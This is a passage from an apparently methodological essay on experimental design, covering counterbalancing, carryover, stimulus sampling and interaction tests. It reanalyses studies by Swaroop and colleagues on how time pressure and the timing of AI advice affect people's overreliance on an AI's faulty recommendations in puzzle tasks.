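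So a large sample makes the groups more alike, but individual people such as Carla and Dev still differ as much as before. With enough people like Carla and enough like Dev, the experimenter can study that difference, for instance by checking whether the new layout helps weak solvers more than strong ones.

In a within-subjects design, what happens in the first half of a session can change what happens in the second. This can bias the results, and recruiting more people does not reduce the bias.

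### Practice, carryover and the order of conditions

Most people get better at alien puzzles with practice. If everyone used the old layout first, the experimenter would mistake some of this improvement for an effect of the new layout. The standard remedy is counterbalancing. With two conditions, half the participants take them in one order and half in the other. Three conditions have six possible orders, and an experimenter can use all six or choose three that put each condition first, second and third equally often.

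Practice effects are the same whichever condition comes first, but carryover effects depend on the order. For example, a participant using a new layout that makes the AI's reasoning easy to check might get into the habit of checking and keep doing it after the old layout returns.

Let s be the average score with the old layout at the start of the session, τ the true effect of the new layout, and p the gain from practice. Let c(new) and c(old) be the carryover from each layout into the second half.

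| Order | First half | Second half | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout first | s + τ | s + p + c(new) | τ − p − c(new) |
| Old layout first | s | s + p + τ + c(old) | τ + p + c(old) |

Averaging the last column gives

estimate = τ − ½ [c(new) − c(old)].

Practice has opposite signs in the two rows, so it cancels, but carryover cancels only if it is the same size after both layouts. Liu and Zhang prove this for the more general case where the effect and the carryover can vary from person to person. Carryover can be large, as long as it is equal on average in the two orders.

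To put numbers on this, suppose the old layout gives an average score of 0.60, the new one adds 0.05 and practice adds 0.06.

| | No carryover | Only the new layout leaves 0.04 | Both layouts leave 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New first: scores in the two halves | 0.65, then 0.66 | 0.65, then 0.70 | 0.65, then 0.70 |
| New first: new minus old | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Old first: scores in the two halves | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.60, then 0.75 |
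| Old first: new minus old | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, the experimenter underestimates the effect by 0.02, half of the 0.04. This happens because the new layout taught people something that lasted, so they kept doing better after it was removed, which made the layout look less useful.

Recruiting more people would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centred on the wrong value, 0.03. With 71 participants, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.065, which includes the true effect of 0.05. With 7,100, it runs from 0.0265 to 0.0335, which excludes the true effect.

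Counterbalancing can also fail because a treatment may work differently at different levels of practice, as *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) notes. If the new layout's effect is 0.05 for a beginner but only 0.02 for someone who has done ten aliens, the counterbalanced estimate is 0.035, which is wrong for both. With only two halves of data, we can't distinguish this from unequal carryover, since the effect is smaller in the second half in both cases. The two orders also need equal weight. If twice as many people got the new layout first as got it second, a simple average over everyone in the no-carryover column would be 0.03 instead of 0.05, because practice would no longer cancel. Averaging within each order first, and then across the two orders, fixes this.

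### Why testing for carryover doesn't solve the problem

The first half of a counterbalanced experiment is a between-subjects experiment, because each participant has seen only one condition. Comparing only the first halves gives the correct 0.05 in all three columns above. An obvious plan is to test whether the effect differs between halves and to use all the data if it doesn't.

Liu and Zhang show that this plan works badly. Subtracting the first-half effect from the second-half effect amounts to comparing the total scores of people who had one order with those of people who had the other. These are different people, so skill doesn't cancel, and the variance is 8σ²(1 + ρ)/n. The correlation ρ therefore makes this comparison less precise, although it made the main comparison more precise. In the running example, an experimenter would need about 1,320 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting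 a carryover difference of 0.04. Measuring the layout's effect between groups takes only 282 people, so an experimenter with 1,320 wouldn't need a within-subjects design.

The plan also makes confidence intervals misleading. Liu and Zhang simulated it with figures based on a real survey experiment in which people rated government spending on a three-point scale. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95 per cent of the time did so 92.4 per cent of the time when there was no difference in carryover. With a difference of just 0.19 points, coverage fell to 43.3 per cent.

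They recommend that researchers argue from their knowledge of the task that carryover is about equal, and then report how large a difference would overturn the result. For a significant estimate that is t standard errors from zero, the smallest difference that would make it non-significant is

2 × (1 − 1.96/t) × estimate.

In eight papers with significant results, the average threshold was 1.17 times the estimated effect. The observed differences averaged 0.35 times the effect, though they were noisy. Liu and Zhang conclude that most of these findings would keep their direction.

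Carryover can more easily overturn the result of an experiment that is only just large enough. If the 71-person study found an effect of exactly 0.05, t would be 2.8 and the threshold would be 0.03, so the result would become non-significant if the old layout left 0.03 more carryover than the new one. Puzzle experimenters have reason to expect carryover too, since their participants are learning a procedure and not just giving an opinion. Carryover may be one reason Swaroop's two experiments gave conflicting results about time pressure.

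Greenwald's main remedy for carryover is to leave time between treatments. That works for a drug, which wears off, but a participant who has found a quick way to rule out medicines will probably still know it the next day.

### When participants notice what is changing

Going through several conditions also shows people what the experiment is about, which Greenwald calls sensitisation. His example is a study of lighting and productivity in which the experimenter changes the room's brightness while people work. Workers who notice may form a theory about how the light should affect them and respond to that theory. Greenwald suggests changing the light too gradually for anyone to notice, or changing several irrelevant things as well.

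A demand effect occurs when participants change their behaviour to fit what they think the study is for. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn's *Experimental Methods* (2012) is a standard reference on the problem. Puzzles offer some protection, because participants can't solve a puzzle that is too hard for them just to please the experimenter. But they can choose how carefully to check the AI's advice, which is what reliance studies measure. A participant who sees a timer appear and disappear every five minutes could easily guess that it is meant to make people copy the AI, and then copy it.

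Switching to a between-subjects design doesn't remove the effects of context. Greenwald describes experiments in which people react to a signal after a delay. People who get only one length of delay learn when to expect the signal, so the single condition also shapes their behaviour. He argues that researchers should choose the design that more closely resembles the situation they want to study. People see newspaper columns by credible and less credible writers side by side, so a within-subjects design suits a study of credibility. Patients with a phobia rarely go through several therapies at once, so a between-subjects design suits a comparison of treatments. By the same reasoning, alternating time pressure is realistic for a doctor who has busy and quiet hours, but alternating layouts is unrealistic if a hospital buys one system and keeps it.

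In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested how much these worries matter in practice by comparing designs in six studies. Repeated measurement tended to give the same results as the usual single measurement, with much greater precision, and they encouraged researchers to adopt it.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults. Each person took part in six short experiments. Two of the six, chosen at random for each person, used a single measurement, and the other four used repeated measurements. In one experiment, people supported more spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". In one of the three samples, this difference was 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale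 when each person saw one wording, and 0.16 when each person saw both.

Across all the experiments, repeated measurement made the effects about 20 per cent smaller (95 per cent interval: 11.5 to 28.5) and cut the standard error by a median of 49 per cent. In the three within-subjects experiments alone, the effects were about 15 per cent smaller, but that could have been chance, and one outlier went strongly the other way. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't make the effects larger. If anything, they got slightly smaller.

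Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement for most purposes. In the layout example, a 20 per cent reduction turns an effect of 0.05 into 0.04, a bias of 0.01. With 71 people, the within-subjects estimate is still more accurate. Its typical error, bias included, is about 0.020, compared with 0.036 for a between-subjects estimate from the same number of people. As the sample grows, the chance error shrinks but the bias stays at 0.01, so the between-subjects estimate is more accurate beyond about 675 people.

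The 20 per cent shrinkage is not a good forecast for puzzles. One suspected cause is that people remember their earlier answer to a survey question and want to be consistent, but each alien is a new question with no earlier answer to repeat. On the other hand, people may get better at puzzles with practice, which doesn't happen with survey questions about welfare.

### Puzzles are a sample too

The calculations so far treat people as a sample from a larger population but treat the puzzles as fixed. An experimenter who tests a layout on 20 aliens wants to know whether it helps with aliens in general, and the layout may suit some of those 20 better than others. Judd and colleagues call both people and items "random factors", meaning that the ones in the study are a sample of those the researcher could have used. They warn that averaging over the items and then analysing only the people produces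 far too many false positives. They had already made this argument in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

Suppose n people each answer the same q puzzles, half with each layout. The experimenter divides the puzzles into two equally hard sets and swaps them between layouts for half of the participants, so that every puzzle appears equally often with each. The variance of the estimated effect is then

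V = a/n + b/q + 4e/(nq),

where

- a is the variance between people in how much the layout helps them
- b is the variance between puzzles in how much the layout helps on them
- e is the leftover variance in a single answer.

More participants shrink the first and third terms but have no effect on b/q.

If a = 0.0025, b = 0.01 and e = 0.1, and there are 20 puzzles, the layout's effect varies from puzzle to puzzle with a standard deviation of 0.10. The terms that involve people are (0.0025 + 0.4/20)/n = 0.0225/n, the same as in the earlier example. With 71 people, an experimenter who ignores the variation between puzzles will report a standard error of 0.018. Including that variation raises the standard error to 0.029.

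| People | Puzzles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | The same 20 for everyone | 0.029 |
| 710 | The same 20 for everyone | 0.023 |
| 71 | The same 40 for everyone | 0.021 |
| 71 | A new set of 20 for each person | 0.020 |
| 710 | A new set of 20 for each person | 0.006 |

Doubling the number of puzzles improves precision more than recruiting ten times as many people. With 20 shared puzzles, the standard error would still be 0.022 even with unlimited participants. Giving each person new puzzles improves precision further, because each new participant also adds to the sample of puzzles. New sets differ in difficulty by chance, so the last two rows include a standard deviation of 0.14 between puzzles. Creating new puzzles for each person is easy with a computer, but finding new cases for each person is rarely possible with court cases or X-rays. The result then applies to other puzzles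 from the same program, but not necessarily to other tasks.

If the layout helped on some aliens and hurt on others, but had no average effect across all possible aliens, an experimenter who ignored the differences between puzzles would report a significant effect about 22 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. With 710 people, the rate would be about 63 per cent, because the large study would measure the average effect for its 20 aliens very precisely and the experimenter would mistake it for the average across all aliens.

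The problem is worse if each puzzle appears in only one condition, because differences in difficulty no longer cancel. With 20 puzzles and the same 0.14, these differences alone would produce a standard error of 0.063, larger than the effect. A researcher who compares easy mazes with hard ones can't put the same maze in both conditions, and so needs many of each. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, add that using too few items can mislead researchers about what they have manipulated. If a study's only hard maze is also unusually dull to look at, nobody can tell whether people copied the AI because the maze was difficult or because they were bored.

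Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten items can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully, and that researchers should look at the result for each item before trusting the average. He reanalysed a study with 20 stories about people who reveal someone else's secret wrongdoing. On average, participants found revealing the secret more acceptable when the wrongdoing was intentional, but nearly half of the stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

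Adding more stories would have given a more precise average without revealing that problem. The same could happen with the aliens if a new layout halved overreliance when the AI recommends a plainly wrong medicine but had no effect when it recommends the second-best one. The average would show a moderate improvement, and adding more aliens in the same proportions would only make that average more precise. The experimenter would have to analyze the two kinds of bad advice separately to find out that people were still missing the less obvious errors.

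## One time-pressure question tested within and between people

Swaroop and colleagues asked whether people copy more of an AI's mistakes when they are in a hurry. They expected this with AI-before because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and move away from it only with effort. Someone short of time may stop too early and end up with the AI's answer. The researchers did not predict this for AI-after, where people work on the puzzle before they see the red box.

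They tested the prediction twice, with the same puzzles and the same simulated AI.

### Four short shifts, with timers in every other one

The team recruited 207 people in the United States through the website Prolific. Participants filled in personality questionnaires, read the instructions and had two attempts to pass a set of three practice puzzles. Those who failed left with $2, and the rest earned $7 for a session that typically took 38 minutes. The team then excluded four people for rushing (under three seconds on at least three puzzles) or spending far longer on one puzzle than on the others, which left 159 participants.

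Each participant worked four five-minute "medical shifts", with a break screen before each. Timed and untimed shifts alternated, and the starting type was random. In timed shifts, one clock counted down the five minutes and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds for the current alien. The second clock turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. With AI-after, it reset to 20 seconds once the participant had given a first answer. Participants did not have to stop at zero, so this clock created pressure only by recommending a pace.

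The type of assistance varied between people. The published test statistics imply about 46 participants in each of the three AI conditions and 20 in the group without AI. The team kept that group small because it served only as a baseline. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from untimed shifts and the second from timed ones.

| First experiment | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance rate |
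|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | – |
| AI-before | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| AI-after | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| Mixed (a random type on each puzzle) | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 0.59 → 0.65 |

Everyone worked faster with the clocks on. But the predicted rise in overreliance with AI-before was only 0.05, with a p-value of 0.13. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05.)

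The team looked at individual shifts and found that people who began without a timer behaved differently in their first untimed shift than in their second. By the second, they had been through a timed shift, and they worked at about the same speed as they did with a timer. Swaroop and colleagues therefore designed another experiment in which each person would experience only one condition.

### One long shift, with or without timers

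They started with 403 people and analysed 316, after removing those who failed the practice puzzles and 12 others for rushing or distraction. The pay and procedure were the same, but each participant worked a single 20-minute shift, either with both clocks throughout or with none. There were again roughly 46 people in each AI group and 20 in each group without AI.

| Second experiment | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance rate |
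|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

This time, overreliance with AI-before rose by 0.18 under pressure (p = 0.008), as the team had predicted.

Some of that rise in overreliance could be accidental matches with the AI's answer, since hurried people without AI also scored 0.15 lower. For a person who ignores the red box, accidental matches would rise by 2.5 percentage points if all the extra mistakes were plainly wrong medicines, and by 15 points if they were all second-best ones. But people in the AI-after groups solve each puzzle alone first, so their overreliance should include all of the accidental matches, and it rose by only 0.08. Accidental matches therefore probably explain less than half of the 0.18 rise.

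The smaller rise with AI-after also fits earlier work by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop's team discusses. In that work, people usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it. For someone who already has an answer and only 20 seconds left, keeping that answer is the quickest option.

### How far the two experiments disagree

In the AI-before condition, time pressure reduced the time per puzzle by 9 seconds in the first experiment and 35 seconds in the second. Based on the published standard errors, this 26-second difference is more than three standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation.

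The disagreement about overreliance is less certain, although one result was significant and the other wasn't. Gelman (2005) warns in *The difference* that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. The two effects here are 0.05 and 0.18. Working back from the p-value, the first has a standard error of about 0.03, and the second has one of about 0.06. The gap between them is 0.13, about two standard errors, which is on the border of significance. The first experiment found a small increase in overreliance under pressure that could be zero or about 0.1, so it shouldn't be described as finding no effect.

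Within-person comparisons can detect effects of that size. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, had 28 participants make assessments with and without time pressure. It measured how far they moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). This shift rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure (p = 0.017). If hurried habits also persisted in this study after the pressure was removed, the real effect of pressure would be larger than 0.06.

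### What persistent habits would predict

Swaroop and colleagues think participants in their first experiment learned to work quickly under time pressure and kept doing so in untimed shifts. With AI-before, the untimed average was 48 seconds in that experiment and 76 seconds in the second. Practice doesn't explain this gap, because the first experiment's untimed shifts were spread evenly across the session and people in the second experiment also had 20 minutes to improve. Practice could, however, explain the change between a person's first and second untimed shifts, so that change doesn't prove the researchers' explanation.

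The published averages allow a rough check that isn't in the paper. Half of the participants had untimed shifts first and third, and the other half had them second and fourth. Only one of these four positions comes before any time pressure. If the effect of pressure persisted completely, people would behave as if hurried in the other three, and comparing timed with untimed shifts would show only a quarter of the real effect. This is the unequal carryover described in the previous section, because only time pressure leaves a habit behind.

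Taking the second experiment's results as the real effect gives these predictions:

| | Effect between people | A quarter of it | Effect found within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved, no AI | 42 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Seconds saved, AI-before | 35 | 9 | 9 |
| Seconds saved, AI-after | 24 | 6 | 9 |
| Seconds saved, Mixed | 22 | 5.5 | 17 |
| Overreliance, AI-before | +0.18 | +0.045 | +0.05 |
| Overreliance, AI-after | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
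| Overreliance, Mixed | −0.06 | −0.015 | +0.06 |

The AI-before results match the predictions almost exactly, though this is partly luck. The calculation gives each shift equal weight, but a slow shift contains fewer puzzles. Averaging over puzzles instead would lower the predictions to about 6 seconds and 0.03, which would both still be compatible with the data.

The other conditions fit less well. Partial persistence would explain some of this. If a share k of the effect remains once the clocks are gone, then

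effect within people = (1 − ¾k) × effect between people.

The response times give a k of 99 per cent for AI-before, 83 per cent for AI-after, 63 per cent without AI and 30 per cent for Mixed. Given the noise, the AI-after figure is compatible with full persistence. The no-AI figure comes from about 20 people per group, so it could be far off. But the Mixed group did slow down again when the clocks disappeared. No value of k between 0 and 1 can explain the Mixed group's overreliance, because time pressure raised it in one experiment and lowered it in the other.

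One reason for the difference might be that copying the red box is an easy habit to keep when the box is always there. People in the Mixed condition saw the box with the question only a third of the time, so they had less chance to form the habit. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Switching back and forth more often usually makes a within-subjects comparison more precise, but the formula implies that it would make the estimate worse here. Full persistence would have left half of the effect visible with two shifts per person, but would leave only an eighth with eight alternating shifts.

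### Other explanations for the gap

Besides changing who got the timers, the second experiment replaced four five-minute shifts, separated by breaks, with one 20-minute shift. A five-minute shift may feel hurried even without a timer, and is more likely to end in the middle of a slow puzzle. If the software dropped unfinished puzzles, four short shifts would lower the average time more than one long shift would.

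The timed results give some reason to doubt that this is the main cause. Apart from the Mixed groups, people under time pressure took about the same time in both experiments (41 and 44 seconds without AI, 39 and 41 with AI-before, 56 and 55 with AI-after). The untimed averages were 14 to 28 seconds lower in the first experiment. If short shifts made people hurry in general, they should have done so in the timed shifts too, unless people under time pressure were already working about as fast as they could. A third group working four untimed five-minute shifts would have settled the question.

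An older experiment did include the comparison needed to isolate carryover. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) had 72 students look for targets with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Each student did two sessions, and the study covered all four combinations of hurried and unhurried sessions. Some students in the unhurried second session had therefore been hurried in the first, while others had not. Students who started under pressure learned that following the aid worked well, and they kept following it in the second session even when they had time to overrule it.

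That habit is sensible with an aid that is 95 per cent reliable, but harder to defend with an AI that gives the best answer 60 per cent of the time. The alien-puzzle participants, however, never learned the AI's accuracy and got no feedback on their answers after the practice puzzles, so they had little evidence that they should drop the habit.

Participants may also carry over information. After one timed shift, they know that the recommended time is a minute per alien. Hiding the clock doesn't make them forget this, and a longer break wouldn't either.

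In a later study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) put everyone under pressure for a single 20-minute shift. This removes carryover from time pressure, but they found signs of another kind of carryover. Participants saw a random mix of assistance before the system assigned them a policy, for 10 minutes in one experiment and about 6 minutes in another. People who overrelied less than most and then received a policy consisting mainly of AI-before matched plainly wrong advice 22 per cent of the time after the longer mix and 41 per cent after the shorter one. The team suggests that the extra minutes gave people time to learn to verify the advice. This finding is tentative because the comparison was exploratory and the two experiments sorted people in different ways.

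The within-subjects result may still be more useful for someone like the doctor with busy and quiet hours. If habits from the busy hours persist, she won't be much more careful in the quiet ones. An experimenter who compared her busy and quiet hours would find little difference and might wrongly conclude that pressure doesn't matter. The between-subjects result fits a comparison of two clinics, one always rushed and the other never.

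### Whether pressure changed which format was best

Swaroop and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that time pressure changes how the types of assistance compare with each other. In the second experiment, the three AI conditions differed significantly in response time (p = 0.007) and overreliance (p = 0.019) with timers, but not without them (p = 0.86 and p = 0.10). With timers, participants in the AI-before condition responded faster and overrelied more than in the other two. The team took this as confirmation of the hypothesis.

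The hypothesis is that the effect of time pressure depends on the type of assistance. Testing this interaction requires directly comparing the effect of pressure across types of assistance. The paper doesn't report that test, but compares the results of separate tests with and without timers, which Gelman warns about.

*Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* shows that testing a group difference separately at each occasion can mislead in both directions. In one invented dataset, two groups differ significantly at the first occasion (p = 0.037) but not at the second (p = 0.116), although the graph shows no sign that the difference changed. In another, the groups do not differ significantly at either occasion, although the difference appears to change in the graph.

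The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that, among studies that could have tested whether a treatment affects males and females differently, only 29 per cent tested for an interaction. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found that 111 of 200 articles whose titles claimed a sex-dependent effect based the claim on separate tests for each sex.

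On the alien puzzles, time pressure saved an average of 35 seconds with AI-before, 24 with AI-after and 22 with Mixed. In an approximate interaction test based on the averages and standard errors, differences this large would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence that pressure speeds people up more with one format than another.

The evidence is better for overreliance, where the changes were +0.18, +0.08 and −0.06, with an approximate p-value of 0.04. Most of that evidence comes from the Mixed groups. For someone choosing between AI-before and AI-after, the relevant difference is 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.07 to 0.27. This problem doesn't affect the main prediction, because the team tested the rise from 0.41 to 0.59 directly.

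*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, cites this result as a sign that showing the recommendation first may give a better trade-off between accuracy and time under pressure. The speed and accuracy figures support that reading, but the hurried AI-before group also matched 59 per cent of the faulty advice, compared with 44 per cent for AI-after. Its accuracy hardly suffered, presumably because people who copy more also copy more of the good advice. A hospital with a less accurate AI couldn't count on good advice to make up for the bad.

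### Advice that appears only some of the time

Swaroop's team included the Mixed condition partly to look for a scarcity effect, in which people follow advice more when they see it less often. Noti and Chen (2022) first reported the effect in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 real cases. For each case, they made a first estimate and, in some conditions, then saw an algorithm's estimate and revised their own.

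Noti and Chen tested whether a system could learn to give advice only when it would help. In one comparison group of 200 people, the advice appeared at random on about a third of cases. People who happened to see it more often followed it less. The frequency of advice had a correlation of −0.23 with how often people adopted the algorithm's exact figure, and −0.29 with how far they moved towards it.

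The difference between conditions was much larger. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it 31 per cent of the time when it differed from their own, compared with 68 per cent in the random group. Noti and Chen calculate that the scarcity effect is strong enough to explain this gap, but caution that other factors could have caused it.

The calculation also requires a long extrapolation. If software shows advice on each of 50 cases with a probability of one in three, nearly everyone will see it on between 20 and 47 per cent of them. A trend within that range may not continue up to 100 per cent. Noti and Chen suspect the cause is that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more, but they leave this for others to test.

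In the second alien experiment, the equivalent comparison was between AI-before puzzles in the Mixed condition and those in the pure AI-before condition, where people saw no other kind. Without timers, overreliance was significantly higher in the Mixed condition (p = 0.001), and people spent less time on these puzzles (60 seconds, compared with 76). With timers, overreliance was not significantly higher, and response times were nearly equal (43 and 41 seconds). Swaroop and colleagues concluded that time pressure already makes people rely on the AI more, and that scarcity adds no further effect.

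The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on little data. At 76 seconds per puzzle, someone in the untimed Mixed group would solve about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes. About five would be AI-before, and only two of those would come with faulty advice. The claim that the effect disappears under time pressure also relies on one result being significant and another not, again without a test of the difference.

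The Mixed condition changes more than the frequency of advice. Participants also get puzzles with AI-after and with no AI, so they practise solving puzzles alone, which people in the pure AI-before group don't have to do. Noti and Chen's random group is a cleaner test because the advice always took the same form.

Noti and Chen found their effect when people answered first, whereas Swaroop's team found theirs only when people saw the AI's advice first (AI-before). Swaroop and colleagues suggest the results differ because deciding about an alien takes 50 to 60 seconds and deciding about a defendant takes about 10, and people may have more faith in a first answer that took more work.

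The first experiment also casts doubt on the result under pressure. The overreliance rate was 0.65 in its timed Mixed shifts and 0.44 in the second experiment's timed Mixed group. That gap is about three standard errors, and persistent habits can't explain it, because people were timed in both cases. The timed Mixed group overrelied more than the timed AI-before group in the first experiment (0.65 and 0.56) but less in the second (0.44 and 0.59). These Mixed figures combine AI-before and AI-after puzzles, so they aren't a direct test of scarcity, but they leave it unclear how people under pressure respond to occasional advice.

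## Whether overreliance is a stable difference between people

In pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues, many participants said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. If people do fall into these two groups and stay in them, software could detect which group a user belongs to and adjust its advice. The team looked for such a difference in both 2024 experiments, then tried to use it in 2025.

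### How well the first half of a session predicts the second

The researchers ranked participants by overreliance rate and called the upper half "overreliers" and the lower half "not-overreliers". In both experiments, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half (p < 0.0001). The test statistics imply that about 70 per cent of people stayed in the same group, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

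That sounds modest, but one person's overreliance rate is a noisy number. Someone who hurries through AI-before puzzles at 41 seconds each gets through about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, about 12 of them with faulty advice. If that person has a 50 per cent chance of accepting each faulty recommendation, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.14.

The same person could easily score 36 per cent one day and 64 per cent the next without having changed. Half a session contains only about six faulty recommendations, which raises the standard error to 0.20. Judging by how widely the published rates vary, people with fixed tendencies would stay in the same group only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The observed 70 per cent is therefore close to the most this measure could show, and it is good evidence that something about a person persists for 20 minutes.

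The persistent difference may not be in reliance, though, because the rate also counts accidental matches with the AI's answer. Weak solvers choose the second-best medicine unaided more often than strong solvers do, in both halves of the session, so the rate partly measures skill at the puzzle. This contradicts Swaroop and colleagues' 2025 argument that accidental matches add about the same amount to everyone's rate and so don't affect comparisons between people.

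In the first 2024 experiment, the team also tried to predict a person's group in the last three shifts from the first five-minute shift alone. This worked when the first shift was timed (p = 0.006) but not when it was untimed (p = 0.64). The team took this difference as another sign that time pressure changes behaviour.

Noise could also explain the failure. A five-minute shift contains about two faulty recommendations. With two, a person's overreliance rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and its standard error is near 0.35. An untimed opening shift probably contained even fewer, because the AI's first two recommendations were always right and, at the unhurried pace of the second experiment, people would see only about four aliens in five minutes. Some people may have seen no faulty advice, which might be why this test included only 41 people, compared with 59 in the timed one. Even if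 everyone's tendency were fixed, a test this small would reach significance only about half the time.

### The half that did better than the AI

In the second 2024 experiment, not-overreliers reached complementarity, meaning they scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. They did so with every type of assistance, with and without timers, while overreliers never did.

This is somewhat circular, because accepting a faulty recommendation both raises a person's overreliance rate and lowers their score. Two equally able people might each see 12 faulty recommendations among 29 puzzles, and by luck one accepts four and the other eight. If the second person would otherwise have found the best medicine in the four extra cases, accepting the advice lowers their total score by about 3 points, or their average by 0.10. The first person might end up at 0.75 and the second at 0.65, on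 either side of the AI's 0.70. Sorting them by overreliance would make a difference due to luck look like a difference in how they use AI.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore sorted people by the first half of the session and compared scores only in the second half. Good luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so this removes the problem in the example. The result barely changed. Overreliers still never beat both benchmarks, and not-overreliers still beat both except with untimed AI-before. There, their advantage over people without AI was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

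The check doesn't account for lasting differences in skill, because it compares people who didn't overrely with other people who had no AI, not with themselves working alone. If those who didn't overrely are better at puzzles, they would beat an average unaided group even if the AI didn't help them. The unaided participants can't be divided the same way, since they saw no advice to overrely on.

With timers, the unaided group averaged 0.51, and a rough estimate from the published figures is that its better half probably averaged a little over 0.6. Not-overreliers scored above 0.70, so skill alone is unlikely to explain their advantage. Without timers, the better half of the unaided group probably averaged about 0.85, so skill could explain all of the not-overreliers' advantage.

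### Measuring overreliance with two questions

For the first experiment of the 2025 follow-up, Swaroop and colleagues wanted to measure overreliance in a way that would work when most of the right answers aren't known. They added probe questions, in which they gave wrong advice to see whether the participant would accept it. Airport security uses a similar method to keep baggage screeners alert.

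The experiment had 147 participants, all under time pressure. During the first 10 minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe, starting with the third. Each person's probes were either easy or hard, and showed the advice either before or after a first answer. Easy probes separated overreliers from not-overreliers better than hard ones did (p = 0.015), presumably because almost anyone may accept bad advice on a hard puzzle. The timing of the advice made no measurable difference. After two probes, about six minutes in, the team could classify people with 92 per cent accuracy. Adding response times, overall reliance or personality scores didn't improve accuracy.

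The paper's introduction describes the 92 per cent as accuracy in predicting overreliance "on subsequent trials". But its methods section defines the target as the person's overreliance rate over the whole first half, which includes the probes. People got through about 14 puzzles in that half. Perhaps six had faulty recommendations, including the two probes, so the answers used to make the prediction were also part of the rate being predicted.

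This overlap can make useless probes look informative. If everyone had the same 50 per cent chance of accepting each of six faulty recommendations, the first two answers would still correctly predict about 66 per cent of the time whether a person's total fell in the upper or lower half. The probes' accuracy in predicting later behaviour is probably well below 92 per cent, since an entire half-session predicted the next one only about 70 per cent of the time in 2024. A fairer test would use the probes to predict how people respond to faulty advice in the second half, but the paper doesn't report one.

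Probes also depend on people not recognising them. The team points out that a doctor would know if a patient was fake.

### Giving different people different assistance

In the second 2025 experiment, 526 people saw a random mix of AI-before, AI-after and no AI until they had answered two easy AI-after probes. The software then classified them and assigned them at random to one of four policies. The personalised policy gave each group the assistance that had worked best for similar people in the 2024 data:

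- Overreliers got AI-before when the AI had the best or second-best medicine to recommend, and no advice when it had a wrong one.
- Not-overreliers got AI-before on nearly everything, including when the AI was wrong. The exception was easy puzzles on which the AI recommended the best or second-best medicine, where they got AI-after.

The "maladaptive" policy gave each group the assistance meant for the other. Of the remaining two policies, one used AI-before throughout and the other continued the random mix.

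Over all participants, the personalised policy was not significantly more accurate than the others (p = 0.11). Among overreliers it beat all three, and among not-overreliers the policies didn't differ significantly. (The test statistics imply that these analyses covered 498 people, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 28.)

The results are easier to interpret when arranged by what people saw. The numbers are average scores minus the AI's average score.

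| Assistance after the probes | Overreliers | Not-overreliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-before, with wrong advice withheld | +0.03 (personalised) | +0.08 (maladaptive) |
| Mostly AI-before, with wrong advice shown | −0.03 (maladaptive) | +0.05 (personalised) |
| AI-before throughout | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Random mix | −0.10 | +0.09 |

The policy for overreliers withheld advice exactly when the advice was plainly wrong. The researchers describe this as hiding the advice when the AI is "uncertain", but in the experiment they made the AI uncertain whenever it was wrong and certain otherwise. They acknowledge that a real model may not estimate its own uncertainty this well.

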